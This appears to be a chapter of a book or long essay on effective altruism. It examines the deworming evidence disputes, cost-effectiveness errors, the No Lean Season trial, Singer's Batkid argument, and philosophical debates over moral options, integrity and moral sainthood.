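Some checks have raised an estimate. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell reviewed its early support for New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their babies vaccinated. GiveWell had predicted that $17 million would avert about 4,000 deaths, and it now thinks the grants were about twice as cost-effective. GiveWell assessed its own work, but it compared the results with a prediction it had made beforehand, which the backers of the PlayPump never did.

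### Deworming: the Kenyan trial

Deworming is a harder test of measurement as a remedy, because experts who have read the same trials disagree about whether it does any good. Parasitic worms infect children through contaminated soil and water. According to Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases*, the drugs cost around 50 cents a person and have no serious side effects, so a school can treat every pupil without testing anyone first.

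The case for deworming schoolchildren rests heavily on one 2004 study by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer. From 1998 a charity treated pupils at 75 primary schools in western Kenya, attended by about 30,000 children. The researchers divided the schools into three groups of 25 by listing them alphabetically and counting off in threes, which is close to random assignment but not the same. One group began treatment in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001. Absence fell by a quarter in the treated schools. Untreated children in the same schools and in schools nearby also seemed to benefit, presumably because treated children spread fewer worm eggs. Test scores did not improve.

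In 2015 epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two re-analyses. In the first, Alexander Aiken and colleagues reran the original calculations and found a programming error that affected the estimates for neighbouring schools. After they corrected it, little evidence remained for some of the benefits to those schools, but the results for treated schools were largely unchanged.

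In the second, Calum Davey and colleagues analysed the data as they would a medical trial, one year at a time. Treatment multiplied the odds of a child being at school by 1.48 in the first year (confidence interval 0.88 to 2.52) and by 1.23 in the second (1.01 to 1.51). Combining the two years gave 1.82, higher than either year alone. The combined analysis also compares the same schools before and after treatment, so anything else that changed between the years could have affected the result. They concluded that the study offered some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias.

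Miguel, Kremer and their colleague Joan Hicks replied that the effect on attendance fades only when analysts make several unfavourable choices at once, such as splitting the data by year and giving a small school the same weight as a large one. The dispute became known as the "worm wars", and much of it concerned differences in how economists and epidemiologists work. Economists usually try to get as much information as they can from their data, while epidemiologists distrust comparisons that the trial's design does not protect from bias.

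A Cochrane review by David Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, also from 2015, was broader and less favourable to deworming. It covered 45 trials and found substantial evidence that treating all children in an area does not improve their average nutrition, haemoglobin, school performance or survival. An update in 2019 reached a similar conclusion. Supporters replied that many children in these trials had few worms or none, so a real benefit to the heavily infected could average out to little or no effect. In a separate analysis, Kevin Croke and colleagues, including Kremer and Miguel, found a small average gain in weight.

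### Twenty years later

The best argument for deworming is now its effect on people's finances rather than their health. Kremer, Miguel and others followed the Kenyan pupils into adulthood. In 2021 Hamory and colleagues reported that, up to 20 years after the programme, people whose schools had received two or three more years of treatment spent 14 per cent more than the others and earned 13 per cent more an hour. Most of the gain went to men and those who had been older pupils at the time.

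These effects are remarkable for a 50-cent pill, especially since test scores had not improved and nobody has shown how the pills could raise earnings so much. Nobody has repeated the study either. GiveWell has therefore counted only about 13 per cent of the measured effect, but deworming still looked worth funding because it is so cheap.

Other researchers have questioned how GiveWell uses the remaining 13 per cent. GiveWell assumes that the gain in income lasts for 40 years without shrinking. In *Deworming and decay*, the Happier Lives Institute argues that the Kenyan data show the gain declining, which would reduce the total benefit by 60 per cent. GiveWell answered that it already discounts the effect heavily and has strong prior beliefs about how such effects develop. One of its researchers later conceded that allowing for a decline would probably lower the estimate, though by less than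 the institute had calculated.

*Economic losers*, a review by the charity analysts at SoGive, raises the further doubt that a worker who earns more because of deworming may be taking a job that someone else would have had. After adjusting for this and making smaller changes, SoGive rated deworming charities at 6 to 10 times as good as cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19.

In 2022 GiveWell removed all four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. According to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, GiveWell still considered them highly cost-effective, since they cost very little and have a small chance of producing large gains in income. But it had decided that a top charity must offer more certainty. Deworming can still receive money from GiveWell's other funds, which take more risk.

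GiveWell's split decision makes sense if donors want different things. Someone who cares only about the expected total benefit will accept a small chance of doing a lot of good, while someone who wants to be fairly sure of having helped will prefer nets. Neither needs to be vain, but being able to say that a gift definitely worked also rewards the giver, and choosing nets for that reason may pass over people who would have gained from the riskier choice.

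### A hundredfold error

Early enthusiasm for deworming owed a lot to errors in a spreadsheet. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major report funded by the Gates Foundation, put the cost of treating worms spread through soil at $3.41 per DALY, which made it one of the most cost-effective treatments in global health. In 2011 GiveWell obtained the calculations and found several errors. The corrected figure was $326.43, almost a hundred times as much. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports that the people who made the estimate confirmed the major errors.

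In a later version that allowed for long-term effects and cheaper drugs, the cost was $259.57 per DALY in sub-Saharan Africa, and ranged from $77.39 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412.22 in the Middle East and North Africa. Even the lowest figure is 23 times the original. GiveWell thought any specialist who looked closely would have noticed the problem. Nearly all the benefit in the original calculation came from a single symptom of one disease, and that symptom is only about a twentieth as severe as the calculation implied.

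The error misled people who were trying to follow effective altruists' advice. Giving What We Can had to revise its recommendations, and GiveWell began to reconsider how far it should use estimates whose workings were not public. A contributor to GiveWell's blog later checked GiveWell's own spreadsheets and found a couple more, much smaller mistakes. A donor moved by photographs and one moved by "$3.41 per DALY" were both relying on something they could not check, but other people can redo the calculation behind a number, as happened in this case.

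GiveWell had warned of this before it found the error. In an early blog post, *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, it described how many approximations and assumptions are needed to make two programmes comparable, and doubted that the resulting comparison was always worth much.

### Textbooks and double standards

MacAskill uses the Kenyan research in *Doing Good Better* to show why charities should test what they do. Kremer and his colleagues had found that extra textbooks did not raise average test scores, and later that deworming reduced absence. In 2018 the writer Alexey Guzey objected that MacAskill judged textbooks by test scores but deworming by attendance, although deworming had not raised test scores either. Textbooks did raise the scores of the strongest pupils.

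Guzey is right that the comparison is uneven. MacAskill has a partial defence, since his book also reports that the dewormed pupils were earning more ten years later. But no one followed the pupils with textbooks for as long, so nobody knows whether they earned more too. The two trials can be compared only on average test scores, which neither programme raised.

In the public exchange that followed, the two men also argued about whether MacAskill had taken cost-effectiveness estimates too literally. MacAskill replied that Guzey was confusing two kinds of estimate, and that GiveWell's warnings were mostly about figures like the $3.41 or the results of single studies, not about its own much more rigorous estimates. That is a reasonable defence of the figure for nets, which draws on many trials, but it does not support the deworming figure, where the estimate of later income depends mostly on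 one study.

### No Lean Season

The worm wars have lasted so long partly because the benefit in dispute takes decades to appear. A charity whose results come within months can find out much sooner that it was wrong, as Evidence Action did with the programme it asked GiveWell to stop considering.

In northern Bangladesh, farm work runs out before the autumn harvest, and poor families go hungry. In 2008 the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered randomly chosen households $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, if someone went to look for work elsewhere. The offer led 22 per cent of households to send a migrant who would otherwise have stayed. Their families ate and spent more. A year later, without any payment, households that had received the offer were still more likely to send someone.

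Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season, which offered tens of thousands of households interest-free loans for the journey. GiveWell recommended it in 2017. That year the charity and its research partners ran a larger trial of the programme as it then operated, and found that the loans increased neither migration nor families' income or spending. Evidence Action stopped seeking donations for the programme in 2018. It closed the programme in 2019, after this result and difficulties with its local partner.

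The first trial may still have been right. Mobarak and other researchers later found signs that the loan officers, who had targets to meet, had favoured people who were likely to travel anyway. A report that counted loans or borrowers' trips would have looked excellent. Only the comparison with households in other villages showed that the programme had changed almost nothing.

Evidence Action already had a successful trial and GiveWell's recommendation, and it still paid for a test that could undermine both.

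### Does measurement favour what is easy to count?

A charity can give bed nets, deworming pills or bus fares to some people and not to others, and then count what happens. The political philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2017), argues that the movement's methods favour programmes of this kind. Observation bias, as he describes it, is a preference for programmes whose effects certain kinds of evidence can show, above all randomised trials. Quantification bias is a preference for benefits that fit a metric such as the DALY over goods like autonomy, hope or a community's control over its own affairs.

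The two biases need different remedies. A campaign for land rights might prevent many deaths, which would be easy to count, but there is only one government to lobby, so nobody can run a trial. A project that gives women more say in their villages could be tested in a trial, but a count of healthy years would miss much of what it achieves. Better estimation methods could help with the campaign, while assessing the village project requires deciding what is worth counting.

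Effective altruists have answered the first objection partly by pointing to what they fund. GiveWell reports that in one year about $303 million, or 71 per cent of the money it directed, went to programmes other than its top charities, and that it has been investigating new areas such as family planning and raising incomes. It also considers factors outside its model, such as AMF's record of working well with the Congolese authorities. But the programmes it lists in that 71 per cent are mostly malnutrition treatment, iron supplements, syphilis screening and clean water, which are less certain than nets but are still health programmes with countable results.

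Other parts of the movement rely less on trials. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, has defended "hits-based" giving, in which a donor accepts that most projects will fail because a few may succeed enormously. It has funded political campaigns and scientific research on that basis. In a 2020 essay on the EA Forum, Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued that promoting economic growth in poor countries would probably do more good than the programmes favoured by people who run trials, even though no trial could prove it. Both are effective altruists, and their argument is close to Gabriel's complaint about observation, put in the movement's own terms. However, a funder who backs a long shot gets little feedback, much like the donors whom the movement criticises.

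GiveWell assigns numerical weights to saving lives and raising incomes. It based them mainly on the views of its donors and a survey of poor families in Ghana and Kenya, with a small share for its own staff. GiveWell has at least consulted some of the people concerned, and anyone who disagrees can change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. The weights do not help with goods that the spreadsheet leaves out. A donor who cares about those has to decide without GiveWell how much they matter and whether a particular charity achieves them.

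## Batkid and the choice between causes

GiveWell's spreadsheet leaves out some goods, such as a sick child's delight. In November 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the city of San Francisco arranged for Miles, a five-year-old who had been treated for leukaemia, to spend a day as the superhero Batkid. About 20,000 people joined in. A month later Batkid became the main example in Singer's article *Heartwarming causes are nice, but let's give to charity with our heads* (reprinted in 2022). Singer thought that only a spoilsport could fail to feel good about Batkid, but he doubted that such feelings were the best guide to giving.

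### What else the money could buy

Make-A-Wish put the average cost of a wish at $7,500. Singer estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could use that sum to save at least two or three children's lives. The Fistula Foundation could operate on about 17 young mothers whose injuries had left them incontinent and shunned, and the Seva Foundation could protect 100 children from going blind. Singer added that Miles's parents, if offered a choice between a day as Batkid and a cure, would surely have chosen the cure.

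The parents' choice shows that saving a child's life matters more than granting that child a wish. To apply this to bed nets, Singer must also assume that donors should be impartial between children, because the nets protect children other than Miles. A donor who thinks she owes more to children in her own city can agree with Singer about the parents and still pay for the wish.

Prices have risen since 2013. Make-A-Wish Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Make-A-Wish Greater Bay Area's *Circle of Wishes Alumni Campaign*, an appeal from early 2026, both give $10,000 as the average cost of a wish. GiveWell's 2026 estimates for saving a life with nets are $3,700 in Ituri and $4,100 across Congo:

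$10,000 ÷ $3,700 ≈ 2.7 lives

$10,000 ÷ $4,100 ≈ 2.4 lives

Singer's "two or three" therefore still holds, although the price of a wish would save only about one child if the risk of dying from malaria in Ituri is at the bottom of GiveWell's range. In *The Most Good You Can Do by Peter Singer*, a 2016 review of Singer's book, Marks imagines that $10,000 might either grant one dying child's wish or save fifty children abroad. That would be $200 a life, about a twentieth of GiveWell's estimate. Marks also describes the child as dying, but most children who receive wishes live with their illness or overcome it, according to Make-A-Wish Arizona.

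GiveWell's common unit shows roughly how valuable a wish would have to be to match the nets. GiveWell assigns 116 units to saving a young child's life, so 2.4 lives are worth about 280 units, the same as doubling the income of a family of four for 70 years. Even someone who cut GiveWell's value for a child's life by nine tenths could find it hard to argue that one day, however happy, was worth as much.

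Singer attributes the appeal of Make-A-Wish to evolution. For millions of years people could help only those in front of them, so one child on television moves them more than thousands they will never see. He thinks knowledge can overcome this tendency. His charity, The Life You Can Save, handed cash to strangers on American streets and let them keep it or give it to the Against Malaria Foundation. They gave the foundation $2,421 of the $2,500. Singer admits that the test was unscientific. The strangers were also facing the person who had just given them the money, and nobody offered them the choice of giving to Make-A-Wish instead.

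### What a wish does for a child

Edna, a hospital volunteer who phoned a radio programme while Singer was a guest, said that she gave "where I can see the results". People can see the results of a granted wish, and researchers have measured some of them.

For *The effects of the Make a Wish intervention on psychiatric symptoms*, Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 66 children with cancer, aged 5 to 12, to receive a wish or to wait for one. According to *Fulfilling end-of-life dreams*, a review of research on wishes for seriously ill people, the children who received wishes had more hope, a better quality of life, and less anxiety and depression. The trial was small, and the children knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may come from the disappointment of those still waiting.

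Roberts, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Wish-Granting Interventions Promote Positive Emotions in Both the Short and Long Term*, surveyed 535 teenagers and 1,062 parents for Make-A-Wish's international body. Up to five years after the wish, about 80 per cent of each group still felt joy "very much" when they thought about it. Around 8 per cent of the teenagers had felt strong sadness at some point in the process. The response rate is unknown, and there was no comparison group. Even so, teenagers are the best authority on their own joy, whereas the Cambridge-Somerville men could only guess whether counselling had kept them out of prison.

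The evidence that wishes also keep children out of hospital is weaker. Patel and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of a Make-A-Wish experience on healthcare utilization*, compared 496 patients at a children's hospital in Ohio who received a wish with 496 who did not, matching them by age, sex and illness. The wish children had 2.5 times the others' odds of having fewer unplanned admissions in the second of two years than in the first, and 1.9 times their odds of having fewer emergency visits. Lincoln Daily News reported that hospital charges fell for 62 per cent of the wish children and 42 per cent of the others. The wish children were also about twice as likely to have savings of more than $10,130, the average cost of a wish at the time.

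The hospital announced this as *Wishes Help Keep Pediatric Patients Out of the Hospital* (2018), but the study cannot show that the wishes were the cause, because nobody assigned them at random. About 77 per cent of wishes involve travel, according to Make-A-Wish Arizona, and a child who is well enough to travel is probably less likely to need an ambulance. Good Morning America noted that Patel sat on Make-A-Wish's medical advisory council. If a randomised trial found savings on this scale, insurers would have good reason to pay for wishes, and donors could spend their money on something insurers don't cover.

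### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Unlike the PlayPump's donors, Make-A-Wish's donors are right about what their gifts do. Singer's complaint is about the last step of effective altruism's argument, which is to compare causes before choosing one.

For nets and wishes a donor can compare the costs directly. Many causes have no such figures, so effective altruists often estimate the good done by an extra dollar from three factors. Scale is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that an extra dollar represents, which is larger where people spend little. When the factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel:

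*good ÷ extra dollar = (good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)*

Suppose a donor has $1 million and is choosing between two imaginary diseases.

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Current spending a year | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Scale: deaths averted by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000 | 50 |
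| Tractability: % solved by 1% more spending | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more spending from $1 million | 0.1 | 20 |
| Deaths averted by $1 million | 20 | 100 |
| Cost per death averted | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The rare disease kills a twentieth as many people and is half as tractable, but it is 200 times as neglected, so a donation there does five times as much good. The result depends heavily on the tractability figure, which is usually a guess. If the rare disease's tractability were 0.01, the same $1 million would avert only 10 deaths, and the common disease would be the better choice. A cause may be neglected because earlier donors tried and failed.

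A cause-neutral donor uses comparisons like this one to choose a cause. Someone who decides to help sick American children and then looks for the best charity for them is giving carefully, but she is not cause-neutral, because she chose the cause before comparing anything.

Multiplying the factors works best when benefits grow smoothly with spending. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that for many causes they don't. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry while other families kept the custom. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the practice ended within a generation. An evaluator who divided a campaign's results by its costs just before that point would have found almost no benefit per dollar and advised donors to give elsewhere.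 Côté and Steuwer accept the usual method for nets and agree that cost-effectiveness should guide donors, but they conclude that nobody can rank charities as finely as effective altruists would like.

### Guide dogs and trachoma

Effective altruists long taught cause prioritisation with the choice between training a guide dog and preventing blindness from trachoma, which the St Andrews feature also used. Toby Ord, Singer and MacAskill all made the comparison, and *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, a 2023 post by the blogger jefftk, quotes an early version from Giving What We Can. Ord put the cost of a dog and its owner's training at about $40,000. In late trachoma the eyelashes turn inwards and scrape the eye, and surgery to correct this cost $7.14 an eye in 2001, with a 77 per cent success rate. For two eyes that makes:

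$7.14 × 2 ÷ 0.77 ≈ $18.50

By these figures, one guide dog costs as much as saving the sight of more than 2,000 people. In a 2013 TED talk, Singer said that curing a blind person of trachoma cost $20 to $50.

A post on the EA Forum, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), pointed out that surgery can prevent blindness from trachoma but not cure it, and that many of the patients would never have gone blind. In 2009, GiveWell had called it "plain wrong" to equate surgeries with cases of blindness prevented. About 10 million people had the late form of the disease, and estimates of the number blind from it ranged from about 1 to 3 million, which suggests that 10 to 30 per cent of patients go blind. Allowing for the fact that the lashes turn in again after half of the operations, GiveWell estimated that 6 to 20 successful surgeries prevent one case. At $20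 to $60 a surgery, preventing a case costs between $120 and $1,200, so the money for one guide dog could prevent roughly 30 to 330 cases.

The fact-check also contained errors. An infectious-disease doctor, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, replied that the fact-checker had confused trachoma in general with the late stage that surgeons treat. She thought that preventing one case probably took closer to two operations than ten, and she was comfortable with an estimate of about $100 per case, which would mean preventing 400 cases for the price of a guide dog. The fact-checker accepted much of this and added a note to the post.

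Singer admitted that he should have said "preventing" instead of "curing", and that he had not checked Ord's figures carefully enough. He suggested dropping the example or using a ratio of 40 to 1, based on GiveWell's rough estimate that cataract surgery costs $1,000 for each severe visual impairment it reverses. A donor who cared only about blindness would still make the same choice at that ratio. But the Batkid article's claim that $7,500 could protect 100 children from blindness, at $75 each, now looks optimistic.

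The fact-checker noticed that speakers told audiences about trachoma and then recommended bed nets, even though eye surgery would seem a better buy than GiveWell's top charities if $100 really prevented a case of blindness. That inconsistency should have aroused suspicion much earlier. The fact-checker thought the speakers had been too eager to accept a number that supported what they already believed.

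### Three girls in Uganda

Effective altruists can also try to help one visible child at a time. Nick, a doctor who runs rural clinics in northern Uganda, described trying this in *Can we help individual people cost effectively*, a 2024 EA Forum post. He and his wife looked for poor people with life-threatening illnesses whose lives could be saved for about $5,500 each, GiveWell's bar at the time. He divided the cost of treatment by the chance that nobody else would have paid, the gain in the patient's chance of survival, and the patient's likely quality of life afterwards.

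| Patient | Cost | Nobody else would pay | Gain in survival | Quality of life | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamunu, severe burns | $600 | 90% | 15 points | 70% | $6,349 |
| Sunday, severe malnutrition | $300 | 50% | 20 points | 75% | $4,000 |
| Angel, blocked heart valve | $3,100 | 90% | 50 points | not reduced | about $6,900 |

Lamunu improved for a couple of weeks, but a fever delayed her skin graft and she died two days later. Sunday gained weight, went home and was thriving some months later. Angel, who was seven and weighed 15 kilograms, was still waiting for her operation when Nick wrote, because Uganda's only heart-lung machine for children had been broken for three months.

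Only Sunday's treatment met the bar. Together, the three treatments cost $4,000 and were expected to save 0.62 lives, or about $6,500 a life, not counting the time spent finding the patients. Nick's estimates took about 15 minutes each, and he first put Lamunu's at around $4,000 by mistake. Over two months he found three suitable patients and turned down about five, and he became less keen on turning the idea into a charity.

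The results are still better than one might expect from choosing children one at a time. At Nick's costs, the money for one Make-A-Wish wish would save about one and a half lives, and the donor could know the children's names. One reader thought the $5,500 bar was too strict for such a charity, because a child's photograph would attract donors who would otherwise have given to something much less effective or not given at all.

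Nick would have helped Angel whatever the calculation showed. He estimated that the same $3,100 could treat over 1,800 patients at his own clinics and perhaps save a couple of lives, compared with about half a life by helping Angel. He valued the connection with the people around him and hoped the experience had made him a better person. Helping Angel therefore partly served his self-image, and he did not hide this.

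### Free to give nothing, wrong to give worse?

A donor can accept all these figures and reply that the money is hers. If she may spend $10,000 on a holiday, it seems strange to say she may not spend it on a sick child.

Pummer, in *Risky Giving*, describes the ordinary view that people have moral options, meaning that they may sometimes do less than the best. Giving a kidney to a stranger would do more good than keeping it, but keeping it isn't wrong, and the usual explanation is that giving it requires a sacrifice. Pummer's case of the runaway train applies the same thought to someone who does make the sacrifice. The donor can keep her $10,000, pay for a wish, or buy nets. The sacrifice may excuse her from buying nets if she keeps the money, but it can't be her reason for choosing the wish over the nets, since both cost her $10,000. Côté and Steuwer build their definition of effective altruism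 on this idea. They leave open whether anyone has to give, and ask only that people who give do so effectively.

The philosopher Joe Horton raised a difficulty for this reasoning in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to crush two children, and a bystander can save one or both, but he will lose his arms either way. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great, and wrong to save only one, because saving the other requires no further sacrifice. But if one option is permissible and another is wrong, a bystander who isn't going to save both apparently ought to save neither. Likewise, a donor who refuses to buy nets ought to keep her money rather than pay for Batkid, which few people would believe.

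Horton's solution is that the bystander's excuse depends on his being unwilling to lose his arms. If he would give them up to save one child, he can't use their loss as an excuse for not saving both, so saving neither would be wrong too. A donor who is willing to give $10,000 to Make-A-Wish therefore ought to buy nets with it. This avoids telling her to keep the money, but it demands more of her than of a miser. Pummer's 2019 reply, *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, argues that someone who won't do the best thing may still do the next best. That is also the safer message in practice, because the people in Exley's experiments readily used a charity's weaknesses as an excuse to keep their money.

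Pummer makes an exception for better gifts that cost the giver more, and a donor might argue that her warm glow qualifies. Suppose the pleasure of making a child like Miles happy is worth $500 to her. Buying nets instead would cost her an extra $500 in lost pleasure, and she must decide whether that is a good enough reason not to save two children. If she says yes, she will struggle to explain why the man at Singer's pond must ruin his clothes. If she says no, it is hard to see why she may keep $500 of her savings when it would help to save a child. Pummer's argument starts by granting that people may keep their money, but its reasons make that harder to defend.

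### Grief, gratitude and strangers

Some donors have a better reason than pleasure for preferring one cause. Richards (2023), in *Ineffective Altruism*, objects that people often give out of grief for someone who died or gratitude for a kindness, and that these motives are deeper than a warm glow. In the Bay Area, families whose children once received wishes are trying to raise $10,000 to pay for another child's wish. A mother who gives to that appeal is returning a kindness, much as she might to a neighbour, and she would not be returning it if she sent the money to Congo.

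Effective altruists can accommodate this. The mother could treat her gift as repaying a debt of thanks, outside the budget to which MacAskill applies the aim of doing the most good. Pummer could say that refusing would be a more serious sacrifice for her than giving up a pleasure. Williams's argument about integrity, which concerns the commitments that make up a person's life, would give her an even stronger defence.

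But hardly any of the 20,000 people in San Francisco can have known Miles. A donor who first heard of him on television owes no debt of gratitude, and his feeling for Miles comes from the coverage, which could as easily have been about a child in Uganda. Personal ties justify fewer gifts than people claim. They also don't justify any particular amount, since a family can express gratitude as well with $100 as with $10,000.

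### Goods that resist a single scale

Richards also argues that philanthropy has aims besides saving lives, such as the arts, religious life and places for public debate, and that the most treasured parts of life often can't be measured. She quotes Singer saying there would be no problem with donating to museums in a world where everyone had enough food, basic healthcare and schooling, and she asks what would happen if all museum funding went elsewhere. Singer's argument is about where the next donation would do the most good, so it doesn't depend on the answer. If museums began to close, the next donation to a museum would do more good than it does now.

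Her point about measurement is harder to answer. People can rank two goods that have no common unit, as when a person prefers a close friendship to a pleasant lunch without putting a number on either. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some goods can't be ranked against each other at all. Suppose a donor is torn between a museum gallery and a village clinic and can't call either gift better. If the gifts were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the gallery, such as one more painting, would make it the better gift, but the donor would probably still be torn. So neither gift is better, and they are not equal either.

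If Raz is right, Pummer's argument gives this donor no guidance, because it applies only when one gift does more good than the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that such choices exist but holds that goods of different kinds can be compared. For example, almost anyone would rank a cure for a fatal disease above a mediocre painting, although health and art have no common unit.

Batkid is much closer to the easy cases. A day of joy and a child's life are different kinds of good, but Singer's question to the parents has an obvious answer, and the nets would probably save more than one child. Choosing between guide dogs and eye surgery is easier still, since both matter because blindness makes life harder. Some critics call that comparison insulting to blind people. Singer replies that if blind people were no worse off, there would be no reason to provide guide dogs either. The museum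 donor has the strongest case of the three for using her own judgement, though she would still have to decide how many clinics she would give up for one gallery.

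## George the chemist: integrity or self-indulgence

The museum donor might add that her love of art is part of who she is, and that a gift chosen by comparing results would hardly be hers. The best-known defence of this kind of thought is Bernard Williams's invented story about a young chemist. It appears in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it.

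### The job offer

George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to keep the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary of his who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this other candidate worries him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

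Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by people's happiness or welfare, and Williams thinks they would find George's choice easy. If George takes the job, his family has an income, his children suffer less and the laboratory's weapons research goes more slowly than it would if he refused.

This reasoning depends on what Williams calls negative responsibility. If only results matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so the extra progress the other chemist would make counts against George's refusal. Williams sees this as an extreme form of impartiality, in which it doesn't matter who receives a benefit or who brings it about.

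Williams pairs George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks utilitarians are wrong about George and probably right about Jim. In both cases he objects that they find the answer obvious, because they see no special importance in the fact that George or Jim would be the one to act.

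### Why Williams calls it an attack on integrity

A utilitarian might try to justify George's refusal by counting his distress at doing the work. Williams argues that this fails, because if taking the job is best before counting George's feelings, his guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards. Williams also gives a reason for ignoring such feelings altogether. If most people in a country cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority, and their discomfort counts, removing the minority might count as the best outcome. Utilitarians can avoid this by ignoring distress that rests on views they consider irrational, but then they must ignore George's too.

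Williams's objection concerns George's commitments rather than his unhappiness. People have projects, ranging from getting enough to eat to following a hobby. Some are commitments, such as devotion to a person, a cause or a career, and people build their lives around them. A utilitarian treats his own commitments as one set of satisfactions among everybody's, so whether George may act on his opposition to weapons depends on who is next in line for the job. If the next candidate were equally reluctant, George could refuse.

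Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction central to his life because other people's plans have changed which action would have the best result. Doing so would alienate him from his own actions, as if he were only a channel for turning everyone's wishes into the best result. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he means the connection between what people do and what they care about most deeply.

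George's story could support this argument better. Williams describes the extreme case of a man who has built his life around a conviction, but says of George only that he opposes these weapons. George is also committed to his wife and children, who need the money, so even a non-utilitarian could urge him to take the job for their sake.

### Clean hands

The obvious objection to George's refusal is that he keeps his conscience clear while other people bear the consequences. His children stay poor, the weapons arrive sooner, and he gets to think well of himself. This is a philosophical version of effective altruism's warning about self-image. Williams describes the charge with a phrase from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, that the accused has "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue".

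In 1973 Williams answered that calling such a refusal squeamish adds nothing to the argument. It invites George to see his reluctance as a utilitarian does, as an unpleasant feeling. George sees it as a sign that the work is wrong, and he can't test that by assuming it is only a feeling.

Williams gave a fuller answer in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay reprinted in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. He assumes that the detestable act really would have better results, because he thinks it is a cop-out for opponents of utilitarianism to reply that those results may never come. He then asks what someone who still refuses is guilty of. The charge of "moral self-indulgence" has to be about motive, because if it meant only choosing the worse result for moral reasons, it would just repeat the utilitarian's disagreement.

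The motive Williams identifies is concern with oneself as a person of a certain kind. A generous woman thinks about what somebody needs and is pleased at the thought of that person being better off, whereas a self-indulgent one thinks about her own generosity and is pleased to express it. Similarly, a man may do something reckless out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Asking "what would a generous person do here?" is not self-indulgent, because the questioner takes someone else's generosity as a model.

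George might say that if others are going to make these weapons, at least it will not be through him. Williams argues that this thought expresses no motive, even though it sounds like a thought about George himself. Anyone who says it must have some further reason for not wanting to take part, such as a fear of being tainted, which can be cowardly, or a plain hatred of the work. Similarly, Williams says that George shows integrity by acting on what he cares about, and that if he acted for the sake of his integrity he would be thinking about himself.

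Hatred of what these weapons do to people doesn't obviously give George a reason to refuse the job. If he cares about the victims, he should want the research to go slowly, and he can slow it by taking the job. To refuse without vanity, he has to believe that making such weapons is wrong in itself, as someone might refuse to betray a friend even to prevent two other betrayals. That belief is about the act and need not involve his self-image. Williams's distinction therefore shows that George may be sincere, but not that he is right to refuse.

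Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagines a man who abandons someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare. If the man does not seem to care much about the people he is supposed to be helping, we may suspect that he cares more about what Williams calls his "image of himself as a virtuous utilitarian". An effective altruist can likewise take pride in being unmoved by Batkid.

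### Does this protect the intuitive giver?

A woman who sees Miles on television and gives because she wants him to have his day is thinking about Miles. She may enjoy giving, and may even notice that it was kind of her, but Williams says that having such a thought is different from acting because of it. This distinction protects her from the accusation of vanity. He also says that it isn't at all easy to tell which motive is at work, in other people or in oneself, which is close to Kant's doubt about the "dear self". Effective altruists who accuse intuitive givers in general of vanity are therefore claiming to know more than they can.

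Williams's defence of George does much less to justify the donor's choice of a wish-granting charity. George would have to do something he finds detestable, whereas nobody thinks it detestable to buy a mosquito net. Nor has the donor built her life around granting wishes. Williams accepts that when a project is not a commitment, it is often perfectly reasonable to tell someone that their satisfaction was already included in the calculation and was outweighed.

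His account of self-indulgence even gives her a reason to look at results, because he says that misdirected concern shows in what gets done. A donor who cares about thirsty villagers will want to know whether their pump works, just as a mother wants to know whether her child's medicine is working. If she would rather not find out, her concern may be for something other than the villagers. Failing to check doesn't prove this, since many donors trust the charity or don't know how to check. But a donor who understands bad news about a charity and doesn't care needs to explain why.

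### Would anyone want to be a saint?

Williams asks what happens when maximising the good conflicts with a single deep conviction. In *Moral Saints* (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf asks what would be left of a person who always did the most good. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. He can't indulge a sarcastic wit, because he has to look for the best in people, and he can't justify the work of making a duck pâté in pastry.

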